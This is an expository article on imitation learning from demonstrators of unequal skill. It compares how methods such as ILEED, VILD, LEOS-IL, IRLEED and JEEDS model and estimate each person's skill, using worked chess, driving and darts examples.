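# Estimating the skill of several demonstrators while learning from them

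## Background: learning from people of unequal skill

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of others doing it. Experts are scarce and expensive, so the recordings often come from people of unequal skill, and usually nobody has measured how skilled each person is. Since 2019, researchers have tried a few methods for learning both the task and each person's skill from the same recordings.

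### Basic terms

A demonstrator is a person or program that supplies recorded behaviour. A state is the situation the demonstrator faces, such as a chess position or the joint angles of a robot arm, and an action is what the demonstrator does there. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. A reward is a number assigned to an action taken in a state, and the return is the total reward over a trajectory, often with later rewards counting for less.

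An imitation learner sees states and actions but no rewards. Behavioural cloning learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that would explain the behaviour, then looks for a policy that does well by that reward.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took the reward to be a weighted sum of known features, such as the miles of motorway a driver covers or the number of left turns. A policy then earns the same expected reward as the expert if its expected feature totals match the expert's. Many policies meet this condition, so Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the distribution over trajectories that matches the totals and is otherwise as spread out as possible.

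### What goes wrong when all the data go into one pot

Suppose two people have faced the same chess position many times, and equally often. The position has four legal moves, one of them clearly best. One person is a good player and the other plays almost at random.

| | Best move | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Good demonstrator | 94% | 2% |
| Near-random demonstrator | 28% | 24% |
| Average of the two | 61% | 13% |

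With enough pooled data, behavioural cloning reproduces the bottom row. A learner that draws its moves from that row errs 39% of the time, compared with 6% for the good demonstrator. The good demonstrator gets ten such decisions in a row right about 54% of the time, and the learner less than 1%.

In this case, always playing the most probable move would make the learner perfect, because the weak player's errors are spread over many moves and the best move is still the most probable one in the pooled policy. This fails if the errors concentrate on one move. Suppose the weak player supplies three quarters of the data, picks one particular bad move 70% of the time and finds the best move only 10% of the time. The pooled policy then gives the bad move 53% and the best move 31%, so always playing the most probable move makes the learner worse, since it plays the bad move every time.

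Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2019) argued more generally in *VILD* that existing imitation methods, when trained on demonstrations of mixed quality, learn roughly the average of everyone's decisions. The weights in that average vary by state, because weak players reach positions that strong players avoid, and nearly all the data in those positions come from weak players.

IRL has the same trouble in a different form. Ziebart and colleagues point out that once the feature totals match, the learner performs as well as the demonstrated behaviour, whatever the true reward weights are. With an expert as the source that is a comforting guarantee. With a mixed crowd it ties the learner to the crowd's average, and Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, state this as their Proposition 4.4. If $N$ demonstrators each give the same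 number of trajectories, and $R(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy under the true reward, then the policy from ordinary IRL satisfies

$$R(\pi_{\text{IRL}}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\pi_i).$$

Feature matching makes the learner's expected feature totals equal to those of the pooled data. If each person supplies the same number of trajectories, the pooled totals are the plain average of each person's totals. The true reward is a weighted sum of the features, so the learner's expected return is the average of the people's returns. For example, if three people earn 100, 60 and 20 points, the learner earns 60. If the weakest of them supplies 80% of the trajectories and the other two supply 10% each, the learner earns 32.

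The result covers only the policy that feature matching produces, so optimising the pooled reward harder might still give better than average performance. This should sometimes work, because the pooled reward contains information about the true one, but it also contains errors the demonstrators share. In a small grid-world test, Beliaev and Pedarsani used simulated demonstrators who went to the top-left corner more often than the true reward warranted, and ordinary IRL recovered a reward that overvalued that corner.

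Pooling is still appropriate in some settings. Ziebart and colleagues fitted a single reward to GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, about 13,000 trips before filtering. They wanted to predict the routes that drivers take, so typical behaviour was the right target. Pooling becomes a problem when the aim is to drive better than the typical driver.

### A common template

The methods that try to do better share most of their structure. The data are triples $(i, s, a)$: demonstrator $i$, in state $s$, took action $a$. Behind the data stands one shared object $\theta$, either a good policy that everyone approximates or a reward that everyone pursues. Each person has a hidden skill parameter $\omega_i$, which may be a number or a vector. A behaviour rule then combines the two into $P(a \mid s; \theta, \omega_i)$, the probability that this person takes this action in this state. Multiplying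 over all the data gives the joint likelihood,

$$L(\theta, \omega_1, \dots, \omega_m) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \prod_{(s,a) \in D_i} P(a \mid s; \theta, \omega_i),$$

where $D_i$ is the set of state–action pairs from demonstrator $i$ and $m$ is the number of demonstrators. Fitting means searching for the shared object and the skills that together make this product large. The search is circular, since judging a person's skill takes some idea of good play, and finding good play takes some idea of whom to believe. Hence the joint fit.

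The methods differ mainly in the behaviour rule. In VILD, a less skilled person intends the right action but executes it with more noise. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) presents ILEED, in which a less skilled person's choices are closer to random. IRLEED, by Beliaev and Pedarsani, describes a person's skill by how strongly their choices favour higher-valued actions and by their own error in judging the reward.

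LEOS-IL, from *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), uses the same variables in the opposite direction, fitting the probability of the demonstrator given the state and action. Its skill parameter is the share of a person's state–action pairs that come from the good policy.

Pooling is a special case of the template. ILEED reduces to behavioural cloning when everyone has maximum skill, and IRLEED reduces to ordinary IRL when everyone has a sensitivity to value of 1 and zero reward error.

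### Why names help when nobody has graded the data

Knowing who gave each demonstration could substitute for knowing how skilled each demonstrator is. Beliaev and colleagues illustrate this with chess: given a large file of games with the players' names but no ratings, a learner can still compare how each player tends to move and so estimate who is worth copying.

In the four-move position, suppose each person follows a shared policy some fraction of the time and otherwise picks one of the four moves at random. A single mediocre player who followed a perfect policy 48% of the time would produce exactly the pooled row, 61% and 13%. Without names, we therefore can't tell from this position whether the data came from one mediocre player or from one good player and one hopeless one. Names let us fit the same rule to the first two rows of the table separately, which gives fractions of 92% and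 4%.

But the data fit equally well if the shared policy finds the best move only 94% of the time and the good demonstrator always follows it. The weak demonstrator then follows it about 4.3% of the time. In both solutions the good demonstrator is 23 times as skilled as the weak one, so the data from this position determine the order and ratio of their skills but not the absolute levels.

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) gave a cleaner version of the argument in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, a paper on combining classifiers. They considered several judges who answer the same yes/no questions. There is no answer key, and the judges' errors are independent given the true answer. Let $e_i$ be judge $i$'s edge over guessing, defined as twice the average of the judge's accuracies on true-yes and true-no questions, minus one. It is 0 for a coin-flipper and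 1 for a perfect judge. If yes and no are equally common among the true answers, and answers are coded as +1 and −1, the covariance between the answers of judges $i$ and $j$ is $e_i e_j$.

Three judges with edges 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 therefore have covariances of 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Somebody who knows only these measures of agreement can work out the first judge's accuracy, because $0.48 \times 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64$ is the square of that judge's edge.

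Two qualifications apply to everything built on this idea. First, if yes and no are not equally common, an unknown factor multiplies all the covariances, so they reveal only the ranking and ratios of the judges' skills. Second, the square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, because three judges who are systematically wrong agree with one another exactly as much as three who are systematically right. Parisi and colleagues settle the sign by assuming that most judges beat chance.

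LEOS-IL is subject to both limits. Pan and colleagues have to assume that demonstrators differ in skill, because if they all followed the good policy equally often, their data would look alike and a demonstrator's identity would predict nothing. The fit can also come out with good and bad swapped. To catch this, the researchers ask an expert to check five state–action pairs, though they found that checking one worked about as well.

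The independence assumption is probably the weakest part when the judges are people learning a craft. Novices who learned the same bad habit from the same teacher will agree with each other, and their agreement can look like skill.

### From annotators to demonstrators

Statisticians had studied this problem in medicine decades earlier. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) set out to estimate the error rates of individual observers compiling patient records when the patient's true answer was unavailable. In their model, each item has a hidden true category, and each rater has a table of probabilities for giving each answer under each true category. The procedure alternates between estimating the true categories and re-estimating the raters' probabilities. Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models* sets out the model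 in modern notation. In *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010) replaced the table with a profile of competence, expertise and bias, so that one annotator could be good at telling ducks from geese and another at telling ducks from grebes. On synthetic data, their estimates matched the true parameters more closely as more annotators labelled each image, and the richer profiles needed more data. ILEED takes its skill vectors from this line of work.

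Demonstrations are harder to work with than labels, and Beliaev and colleagues list several reasons. The first is that people visit different states. Welinder and colleagues could ask 40 annotators about the same photograph of a bird, but two chess players rarely reach the same middlegame. Comparing the players therefore depends on the fitted policy, which must estimate good play in positions that perhaps only one of them saw. If the policy model is poor, the skill estimates will be poor too. Beliaev and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes that every demonstrator has some chance of visiting every state, which is a strong assumption for real players.

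States also depend on earlier actions. An annotator's mistake on one photograph doesn't make the next one harder to label, but a weak chess player's mistakes create difficult positions in which the player makes more mistakes. Some apparent lack of skill late in a game is therefore the result of one early blunder. The learner's errors compound too, because a small copying error leads to a state that the data barely cover, where its next prediction is worse. Tangkaratt and colleagues expect this problem to be more severe with mixed demonstrators, whose data come from very different states, so they learn a reward instead of cloning actions.

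Several actions can be good in the same situation. A chess game can begin well in more than one way, whereas the question of whether a photograph contains the bird has only one correct answer. Suppose that nine of ten equally strong players always open by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and the tenth always advances the queen's pawn two squares. We then take one game from each player and apply the same rule as before, in which each person either follows the shared policy or picks at random, here from White's 20 legal first moves.

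If the shared policy includes both openings in the observed proportions and everyone follows it, the ten first moves have probability $0.9^9 \times 0.1$, or about 0.039. If the shared policy contains only the king's pawn opening and the tenth player moves at random, the probability is $1/20 = 0.05$. The second explanation has the higher likelihood, and further games from the same players widen the gap. Maximum likelihood based on opening moves alone therefore estimates the tenth player's skill as zero, even though that player is good.

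## Skill as closeness to a shared policy

The simplest way to define skill is by how closely each person follows one good policy. ILEED, LEOS-IL and VILD all do this. They make different assumptions about what happens when someone departs from the policy, and none of their skill parameters reflects how much a departure worsens the outcome.

Suppose two players face a position with four moves worth 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0 points, and each finds the best move 70% of the time. When they miss it, the first player always plays the 0.95 move and the second always plays the 0-point move, so they average 0.985 and 0.70 points per decision. If the shared policy always plays the best move, ILEED's rule gives both players a skill of 0.6, because it considers only how often they depart from that policy.

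### Following the policy or picking at random

When the actions form a finite list $A$, Beliaev and colleagues write the policy of person $i$ as

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i\, \pi(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i}{|A|}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the shared policy, $|A|$ is the number of actions on the list, and $\rho_i$ is the person's mixture weight, between 0 and 1. As in the earlier four-move example, the person in effect tosses a biased coin at every decision to decide whether to follow the shared policy or pick at random. The full model lets $\rho_i$ change with the state, but Beliaev and colleagues gave each person a single value in three of their four experiments.

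Suppose the shared policy has two acceptable moves out of four. Ana has a mixture weight of 0.9 and Ben has 0.4.

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared policy | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Ana (0.9) | 74.5% | 20.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Ben (0.4) | 47% | 23% | 15% | 15% |

Move 2 is almost no evidence of skill, because the shared policy plays it about as often as random choice would. Moves 3 and 4 are much more informative, because Ben plays one of them 30% of the time and Ana 5%. Ben's weight is the 40% of the time that he follows the policy, but he plays one of the two good moves 70% of the time because his random picks often land on them too.

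How often random picks land on good moves depends on the length of the list. If the shared policy always plays a single best action, the error rate is

$$(1-\rho_i)\,\frac{|A|-1}{|A|}.$$

With a weight of 0.4, Ben errs 30% of the time when there are two actions, 45% when there are four and 57% when there are twenty. Conversely, a person who errs 30% of the time has a weight of 0.4 with two actions, 0.6 with four and 0.68 with twenty. Mixture weights from different tasks are therefore not comparable. The number of actions varies even within chess, where a player in check may have one legal move and a player in an open middlegame may have forty.

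The programmer partly chooses how long the list of actions is. If we add sixteen actions that nobody ever takes to a list of four, the estimated weight of a person who errs 30% of the time rises from 0.6 to 0.68, although the person's behaviour is the same. The chess learner in Beliaev and colleagues' experiment was not given the rules of the game, so its list of moves presumably included illegal ones.

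With this kind of noise, the weights multiply. If the shared policy is itself a noisy copy of a better policy, with weight 0.8, then a person who follows the shared policy with weight 0.5 follows the better one with weight 0.4. Beliaev and colleagues prove that this is the general form of the ambiguity in the earlier four-move example, where the data determined only the ratio of two people's skills. In any one state, a fit can use a noisier policy and raise everybody's weight by the same factor.

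### Spreading out when actions are continuous

A steering angle or the movement of a robot's wrist can take any value in a range. For such actions Beliaev and colleagues describe the shared policy as a sum of normal distributions, each one a good way to act in that state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_j w_j\, \mathcal{N}\big(a;\ \mu_j(s),\ \sigma_j^2(s)\big).$$

Person $i$ has the same weights $w_j$ and centres $\mu_j$, but every variance grows to $\sigma_j^2/\rho_i$. If an expert turns the wrist by 30° with a standard deviation of 2°, a person with skill 0.25 also centres on 30°, with a standard deviation of 4°. At skill 0.04 the standard deviation is 10°.

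The same symbol therefore means different things in the two versions. With a finite list of actions, a person with skill 0.25 follows the policy a quarter of the time and chooses at random otherwise. With continuous actions, that person is always roughly right but typically misses by twice as much as the expert.

Widening can have odd consequences when there are several good ways to act. Suppose a driver can pass an obstacle by steering 20° left or 20° right, and an expert does each half the time with a standard deviation of 5°. The expert steers within 5° of straight ahead, into the obstacle, about 0.1% of the time. A driver with skill 0.0625 has a standard deviation of 20°, so the two humps merge and the driver steers into the obstacle about 12% of the time. Straight ahead becomes the most likely direction. A few drivers do dither like this, but most bad drivers probably pick a side and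 then steer too much or too little.

Beliaev and colleagues applied the continuous version to recordings of six people using a robot arm to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. The recordings came in three groups, from better, okay and worse operators. The model treats the worse operators as attempting the same motions as the better ones but scattering more widely around them. It cannot represent an operator who habitually approaches the rod from a bad angle. Beliaev and colleagues call their model of suboptimal behaviour simple and list kinds of error other than noisy actions as future work.

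### A second policy for the mistakes

Real beginners rarely choose at random. Learner drivers brake late, and novice chess players bring the queen out too early. Pan and colleagues allow for this by replacing random choice with a second, unknown policy. Let $d^{*}(s,a)$ be the share of its time that the good policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, and let $d^{\text{sub}}(s,a)$ be the same share for the bad policy. The data from person $i$ then follow

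$$d_i(s,a) = \alpha_i\, d^{*}(s,a) + (1-\alpha_i)\, d^{\text{sub}}(s,a),$$

where $\alpha_i$ is LEOS-IL's symbol for the mixture weight. The bad policy can have any shape, so it can favour one particular wrong action in each state, and nobody has to know in advance what it looks like.

In LEOS-IL, the coin toss determines the whole state–action pair, rather than only the action in a state the person has already reached, as in ILEED. The state itself therefore counts as evidence of skill. Suppose a good chess policy is a queen down 1% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, and both would make the same obvious recapture there. If the data contain equal amounts of each policy, the probability that this recapture came from the good policy is $0.01/(0.01+0.20)$, or about 5%. Under ILEED's rule, the recapture would count as an ordinary good move.

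The 5% is wrong as a grade for the decision to recapture. But LEOS-IL later turns these scores into a reward for training a new policy, and for that purpose a low score is sensible when the player is a queen down.

Pan and colleagues note that the formula is a statistical description of each person's data, not a model of someone switching between the two policies while acting. Suppose the good policy never enters a certain dead-end corridor and the bad policy never turns back once inside. Someone who switches between them at each step will sometimes turn back halfway down. Neither policy alone ever does this, so the formula gives that state-action pair a probability of zero.

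The stronger assumption is that everybody is bad in the same way, because $d^{\text{sub}}$ is the same for everyone and only $\alpha_i$ differs. A person with a weight of 0.6 has four times as much bad data as a person with a weight of 0.9, so the model implies that they make every mistake peculiar to the bad policy four times as often. If one driver brakes late and never drifts out of lane, while another drifts and never brakes late, no pair of weights strictly between 0 and 1 can describe them both. Since the weights can capture only one dimension of difference between people's data, the skill estimates for these two drivers may well reflect driving style instead.

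Pan and colleagues also assume that some pairs in the data, which they call anchor points, come only from the good policy and others only from the bad one. The absolute level of $\alpha$ depends on this assumption. Two people with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same data as two people with weights of 1 and 0 if we redefine the good policy as the first person's behavior and the bad policy as the second's. Anchor points rule out this redefinition because it would make every pair occur in both policies.

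In the experiments, the demonstrators shared one bad policy by construction. Pan and colleagues trained simulated robots, kept the final version of each as the good policy and an early version as the bad one, and mixed pairs from the two to create six demonstrators. In the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, the final version earned about 6,766 points and the early version about 1,266. An early version represents an unskilled demonstrator much better than random choice does, because it has learned something and its errors are structured. But six people would be very unlikely to all make the same mistakes as one half-trained robot.

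### The right intention, badly performed

VILD places the error after the decision. In the model of Tangkaratt and colleagues, a person in state $s$ intends an action $a$ drawn from the shared policy and then performs a slightly different action $u$, where

$$u \sim \mathcal{N}(a,\ C_i).$$

The recording contains $u$ but not $a$. The difference between them is execution noise, and the covariance $C_i$ describes its size for person $i$. In the experiments, $C_i$ has one variance for each component of the action, so a demonstrator can be steady in one joint and shaky in another. Smaller variances mean more skill. VILD obtains the shared policy through a learned reward, but the noise does not depend on that reward, so a person's skill still depends on how close their actions are to the shared policy's, not on how much reward their errors lose.

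If the shared policy has variance $v$ in some state, VILD adds to it, giving a person's actions variance $v + c_i$, whereas ILEED scales it, giving $v/\rho_i$. The two models can therefore give the same variance in one state and different variances in another. The table shows the standard deviation of the performed action for a person with $\rho_i = 0.25$ under ILEED and $c_i = 12$ under VILD.

| | Expert | ILEED | VILD |
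|---|---|---|---|
| State that demands precision | 0.5° | 1° | 3.5° |
| Ordinary state | 2° | 4° | 4° |
| State that leaves freedom | 5° | 10° | 6.1° |

VILD seems to describe a tremor better, since a tremor does not shrink when the task becomes delicate. ILEED's version suits a person who takes more care when the task requires it.

The noise model also determines how closely the estimate of an intended action follows the performed one. Suppose a good policy would turn the wrist by 30° on average, with a standard deviation of 2°, and somebody turns it by 40°. If that person's execution noise has a standard deviation of 1°, the best estimate of the intended action is 38°. If the standard deviation is 10°, the best estimate is 30.4°. For a shaky person, then, VILD largely replaces the performed action with what a good policy would have done.

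Tangkaratt and colleagues chose the normal distribution because it is a reasonable description of human movement. They also derived a version with the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails and suits people who occasionally do something wild. To see what happens when the noise model is wrong, they created two sets of data from ten simulated demonstrators. In the first set the noise was normal with a constant standard deviation, from 0.01 for the best demonstrator to 1.0 for the worst, which is the model that VILD fits. In the second set the variance changed with time and with the size of the movement:

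$$u \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(a,\ \operatorname{diag}\!\left(b_i(t)\, \frac{\lVert a \rVert_1}{n}\right)\right).$$

The fraction is the average size of the $n$ components of the intended action, so big movements are noisier than small ones. The factor $b_i(t)$ comes from a random process whose spread grows over the trajectory. Tangkaratt and colleagues produced this process by time-reversing a standard one in which fluctuations die away. Both features imitate findings about human motor control.

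One fixed variance per person cannot match this noise, because the same value has to cover both gentle early movements and violent late ones. The test is still mild, since the noise remains centred on the intended action and so nobody errs consistently in one direction.

A demonstrator's noise level is a poor guide to its performance. With constant noise of 0.25, the Ant demonstrator's return fell from 4,349 to 536, while a two-legged walker's fell only from 4,963 to 4,362. A simulated humanoid with noise of 0.4 had a return of 5,220, slightly more than the 5,093 of the noiseless policy. VILD's measure of skill would still rate the ant and the walker as equally skilled, and the humanoid as less skilled than either because its noise is higher.

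### Aim and hand

VILD assumes that every demonstrator intends the right action, so it treats every error as one of execution. ILEED's rule for finite lists of actions is easier to read as a model of bad decisions. A darts player can make both kinds of error, by choosing a poor target or by missing the chosen one.

Imagine a simplified board with two strips, far enough apart that a throw at one never lands on the other. One strip is 2 cm wide and worth 10 points, and the other is 12 cm wide and worth 6. Everything else scores zero. One player's throws have a standard deviation of 0.5 cm across the strips, and the other's have 4 cm. Their expected points per throw are:

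| | Aims at narrow strip | Aims at wide strip |
|---|---|---|
| Steady hand | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| Shaky hand | 2.0 | 5.2 |

A steady player who aims at the wide strip throws well but has chosen a poor target, and loses 3.5 points per throw as a result. For a shaky player, the wide strip is the best target. The steady player scores 6.0 and the shaky player 5.2, so their results look similar even though the first should aim elsewhere and the second should practise throwing.

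The example also shows a problem with assuming a single shared policy. VILD supposes that both players intend the same actions, but if one has steadier hands than the other, they should intend different ones. Likewise, a novice driver who leaves extra room because their steering is unsteady is making a good decision, even though it departs from the expert's policy.

In *Estimating Agent Skill in Continuous Action Domains*, Archibald and Nieves-Rivera (2024) tried to estimate the two skills together. Their earlier paper, *Execution Skill Estimation*, introduced the problem of estimating execution skill. This is hard because an observer sees where the dart lands but not where the player aimed. If the aim were visible, execution skill would be the standard deviation of the misses.

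In the 2024 study, execution skill is the standard deviation $\sigma$ of a player's throwing noise. Decision-making skill is a rationality coefficient $\beta$ (they write $\lambda$), which sets how strongly the player favours targets with a higher expected score, given that player's own noise. Their main method, JEEDS, considers many combinations of the two. For each combination it computes the probability of the landing point $x$ by adding up all the targets $t$ that the player might have had in mind:

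$$P(x \mid \sigma, \beta) = \sum_{t} P(t \mid \sigma, \beta)\ \mathcal{N}(x;\ t, \sigma^2).$$

A dart that lands in a poor spot may have been aimed well and missed by a lot, or aimed badly and missed by a little. The two explanations can be distinguished over many throws at boards with different layouts, because the best target moves while the unsteadiness of the hand stays the same. JEEDS requires the score of every point on the board to make this distinction. An imitation learner does not have these scores, so these studies show what is possible under easier conditions than those of VILD or ILEED.

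In the main two-dimensional experiment, Archibald and Nieves-Rivera simulated players on a board with a radius of 170 mm and reshuffled the numbers before every throw. The throwing noise ranged from 3 to about 150 mm, and each player threw 1,000 darts. There were four types of player:

- The rational player always chooses the best target for their own hand.
- The softmax player favours better targets to the degree set by $\beta$, as JEEDS assumes.
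- The flip player chooses the best target with some probability and otherwise aims at random, much like a person in ILEED's model.
- The deceptive player settles for a set fraction of the best expected score and, among the targets that give it, picks the one farthest from the best target.

The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimates after 1,000 throws. The first column is for a simpler method that uses only the points scored and assumes everybody aims perfectly. The last column concerns decisions, on a scale where 0 is the score from random aiming and 1 is the score from perfect aiming.

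| Player | Hand, assuming perfect aim | Hand, JEEDS | Decisions, JEEDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 4.2 mm | 5.1 mm | 0.05 |
| Softmax | 26.5 mm | 5.7 mm | 0.35 |
| Flip | 19.6 mm | 7.2 mm | 0.21 |
| Deceptive | 25.9 mm | 14.9 mm | 0.19 |

Assuming perfect aim works well when players do choose the best targets. Otherwise, points lost through bad targets are mistaken for points lost through poor execution, and the error grows about fivefold or more. JEEDS mostly avoids this, even for flip players, who choose targets differently from the way it assumes. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera also tried a version that needs less computation because it keeps separate beliefs about the two skills instead of beliefs about their combinations. Its error for softmax and flip players was about 26 mm, so nearly all the benefit came from considering the skills jointly.

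Decision-making skill was much harder to estimate. An error of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1 is very large. Guessing 0.5 for every player would give an error of 0.29 if the true values were spread evenly. Throwing noise caused much of the problem. Once it passed 100 mm, the decision estimates were very inaccurate, because it is hard to infer where a player was aiming from darts that land all over the board.

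The decision error also depends on the task. In a second game, where players started at 201 points and had to reach exactly zero, it was only about 0.09 for softmax players.

Archibald and Nieves-Rivera then applied JEEDS to baseball, where nobody knows a pitcher's true skill. They chose the ten Major League pitchers who allowed the fewest walks per inning in 2021 and the ten who allowed the most. A walk lets the batter advance freely to first base, and usually means the pitcher kept missing the strike zone. Using up to 1,000 pitches of each type of fastball, JEEDS estimated a throwing noise of 0.64 to 0.73 feet for the first group and 0.75 to 0.97 feet for the second. The two ranges did not overlap, but choosing pitchers from the extremes made the groups easier to separate.

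Six of the ten pitchers with the highest estimated decision-making skill were also among those who gave up the most walks. These estimates could be right, since a pitcher with poor control may survive in the major leagues by choosing targets well. But Archibald and Nieves-Rivera know of no baseball statistic that could confirm them, and in the darts experiments decision-making was the less reliable of the two skill estimates.

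All these estimates assume that a person's noise is equally large in every direction and never changes. *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains* (Nieves-Rivera and Archibald, 2024) drops both assumptions. If a darts player's throws scatter more up and down than sideways, describing the noise takes three numbers instead of one: a variance in each direction and a correlation between them. A billiards shot has five dimensions, so it takes at least five numbers. The method also lets skill drift from one observation to the next, so it can track an athlete who tires during a match or declines over a career. VILD was also tested on noise that changes over time, but it fits a single fixed covariance to that noise.

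### A person who always makes the same mistake

Suppose Carol faces ten kinds of chess position equally often, each with four possible moves. She always plays the best move in nine of them and the same wrong move in the tenth.

If the shared policy always plays the best move, ILEED's rule gives Carol a skill of 0.87, the same as someone who errs at random in 10% of decisions. The rule then predicts that Carol will get the tenth position right 90% of the time, but she never does.

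The joint fit makes matters worse because it can also change the shared policy. Suppose Carol and nine perfect players each make one decision in each kind of position. One explanation is that the shared policy is perfect and Carol's skill is 0.87, which gives the data a probability of $0.9^9 \times 0.033$, or about 0.013. Another is that the shared policy plays Carol's wrong move 10% of the time in the tenth position and everybody follows it exactly, which gives $0.9^9 \times 0.1$, or about 0.039. The second explanation makes the data three times as likely, and this ratio grows with further rounds. Maximum likelihood therefore favors giving Carol full skill and copying her mistake into the policy.

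The opposite happened in the earlier example of opening moves, where the same rule gave a good but unusual player a skill of zero because that player's one unusual move was the whole record. Carol's unusual move comes with nine good decisions, and changing the policy slightly worsens the fit less than lowering the probability of all nine would. In both cases, the rule does not distinguish an unusual good move from a bad one.

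LEOS-IL can represent Carol's mistake, provided weak players make it too. If they make it more often than she does, the mistake belongs to the shared bad policy and Carol's weight comes out slightly below 1, as it should. But if only Carol makes the mistake, LEOS-IL scores it wrongly. Suppose her weight is 0.9, a weaker player called Dan has a weight of 0.6, and they supply equal amounts of data. A pair from the good policy then comes from Carol with probability $0.9/(0.9+0.6)$, or 60%, while a pair from the bad policy comes from her with probability $0.1/(0.1+0.4)$, or 20%. LEOS-IL learns its scores by predicting who produced each pair. Because the mistake always comes from Carol, the good policy explains it better, and it gets a high score. By the same arithmetic, a good move that only Dan makes gets a low score.

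With continuous actions, the mistake becomes a steady offset. Suppose the shared policy turns the wrist by 30° with a standard deviation of 2°, and Carol turns it by 40° with the same standard deviation. Both VILD and ILEED centre her actions on 30°, so they can only model the extra 10° as spread. VILD gives her execution noise with a standard deviation of 10°, and ILEED gives her a skill of about 0.04. A demonstrator whose turns really scattered that widely around 30° would get the same values, even though subtracting 10° from each of Carol's turns would make her recordings match an expert's.

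Giving each person their own offset would solve this, but we could then turn the whole shared policy by 10°, change everybody's offset to compensate, and fit the data exactly as well. To choose between these fits, we would have to assume that the offsets average to zero or that a particular person has none, and neither assumption is safe for people who learned from the same teacher.

The deceptive darts player most resembles Carol in these experiments, because that player's errors follow a rule instead of chance. JEEDS was off by about 15 mm on such players, compared with 6 mm on softmax players. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera's older method, from *Bayesian Execution Skill Estimation*, relies on the assumption that a player usually aims at one of a short list of good targets. When they later tested it on deceptive players, its error was between 45 and 48 mm, depending on the setting. They attributed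 this error to the method's reliance on the distance between a throw and the listed targets, since deceptive players deliberately aim far from the best targets.

Simulated tests of ILEED, VILD and LEOS-IL have not gone even this far. Their demonstrators err uniformly at random, with noise centred on the right action, or by following one bad policy that they all share. The human recordings in the ILEED experiments surely contain private habits, but Beliaev and colleagues did not identify them, so nobody knows how those habits affected the skill estimates.

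Dawid and Skene's error tables for medical observers can represent a consistent mistake directly. If an observer always records mild cases as moderate, one cell of the table has a large number in it. Describing a demonstrator this way would require either a table for every state or a theory of how a habit in one state carries over to similar ones. Carol would have to record a great many games before anybody could fill in all those tables, and none of these three models includes a theory of how a habit of making one particular mistake carries over.

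## Skill as sensitivity to the value of actions

Skill can also be defined as how strongly a person's choices depend on the differences in value between actions. On this definition, a skilled player may often pick the second-best move when it is nearly as good as the best, but hardly ever picks one that is much worse. The rationality coefficient that JEEDS fitted to darts players measures skill in this sense, and IRLEED assigns one to each demonstrator.

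### Boltzmann choice

The value of an action, written $Q(s,a)$, is the total reward a person can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, including later rewards. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard definition, which assumes that the person acts optimally from the next step on. A chess move that wins a pawn now and loses the queen two moves later therefore has a low value. Under Boltzmann choice, person $i$ picks actions with probability

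$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta_i\, Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta_i\, Q(s,a')\big)}.$$

If the rationality coefficient $\beta_i$ is 0, every action is equally likely. As it grows, the best action takes nearly all the probability. When there are only two actions, their values matter only through the gap $\Delta$ between them, and the person picks the worse one with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta_i \Delta}}.$$

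Suppose a person meets two kinds of state equally often, each with two actions. The actions differ in value by 0.1 points in one kind and by 3 points in the other. The table compares a coefficient of 2 with a mixture weight of 0.8, where the shared policy always takes the better action.

| | Errors, gap of 0.1 | Errors, gap of 3 | Average loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice, $\beta = 2$ | 45% | 0.25% | 0.026 points |
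| Mixture weight of 0.8 | 10% | 10% | 0.155 points |

The Boltzmann chooser makes more than twice as many errors but loses only about a sixth as many points, because nearly all its errors are small. Boltzmann choice suits a person who weighs the options and can't tell close ones apart. The mixture suits lapses of attention, which are equally likely whatever the stakes. Bajgar and colleagues mention a similar alternative to Boltzmann choice, in which the expert acts rationally apart from rare deviations.

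### Telling the two rules apart

If we know the values of the actions, a modest amount of data is enough to tell the two choosers apart. In the state with a gap of 3, the person with a mixture weight of 0.8 makes fifty decisions without an error only 0.5% of the time, while the Boltzmann chooser does so 88% of the time.

Which wrong action a person picks also helps in estimating their skill. ILEED's rule gave a skill of 0.6 to both players who found the best of four moves 70% of the time, although one always missed with the 0.95-point move and the other with the 0-point move. The best-fitting rationality coefficient, at which the rule that uses it averages as many points per decision as the player, is about 17 for the first player and 0.58 for the second.

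Boltzmann choice describes the first player well. If that player gets seven of ten decisions right, the data are 27 times as likely under a coefficient of 17 as under a mixture weight of 0.6. For the second player, the data are 67 times as likely under the mixture as under Boltzmann choice. With a coefficient of 0.58, Boltzmann choice predicts that this player finds the best move only 30% of the time. It cannot represent somebody who usually plays the best move and otherwise plays the worst.

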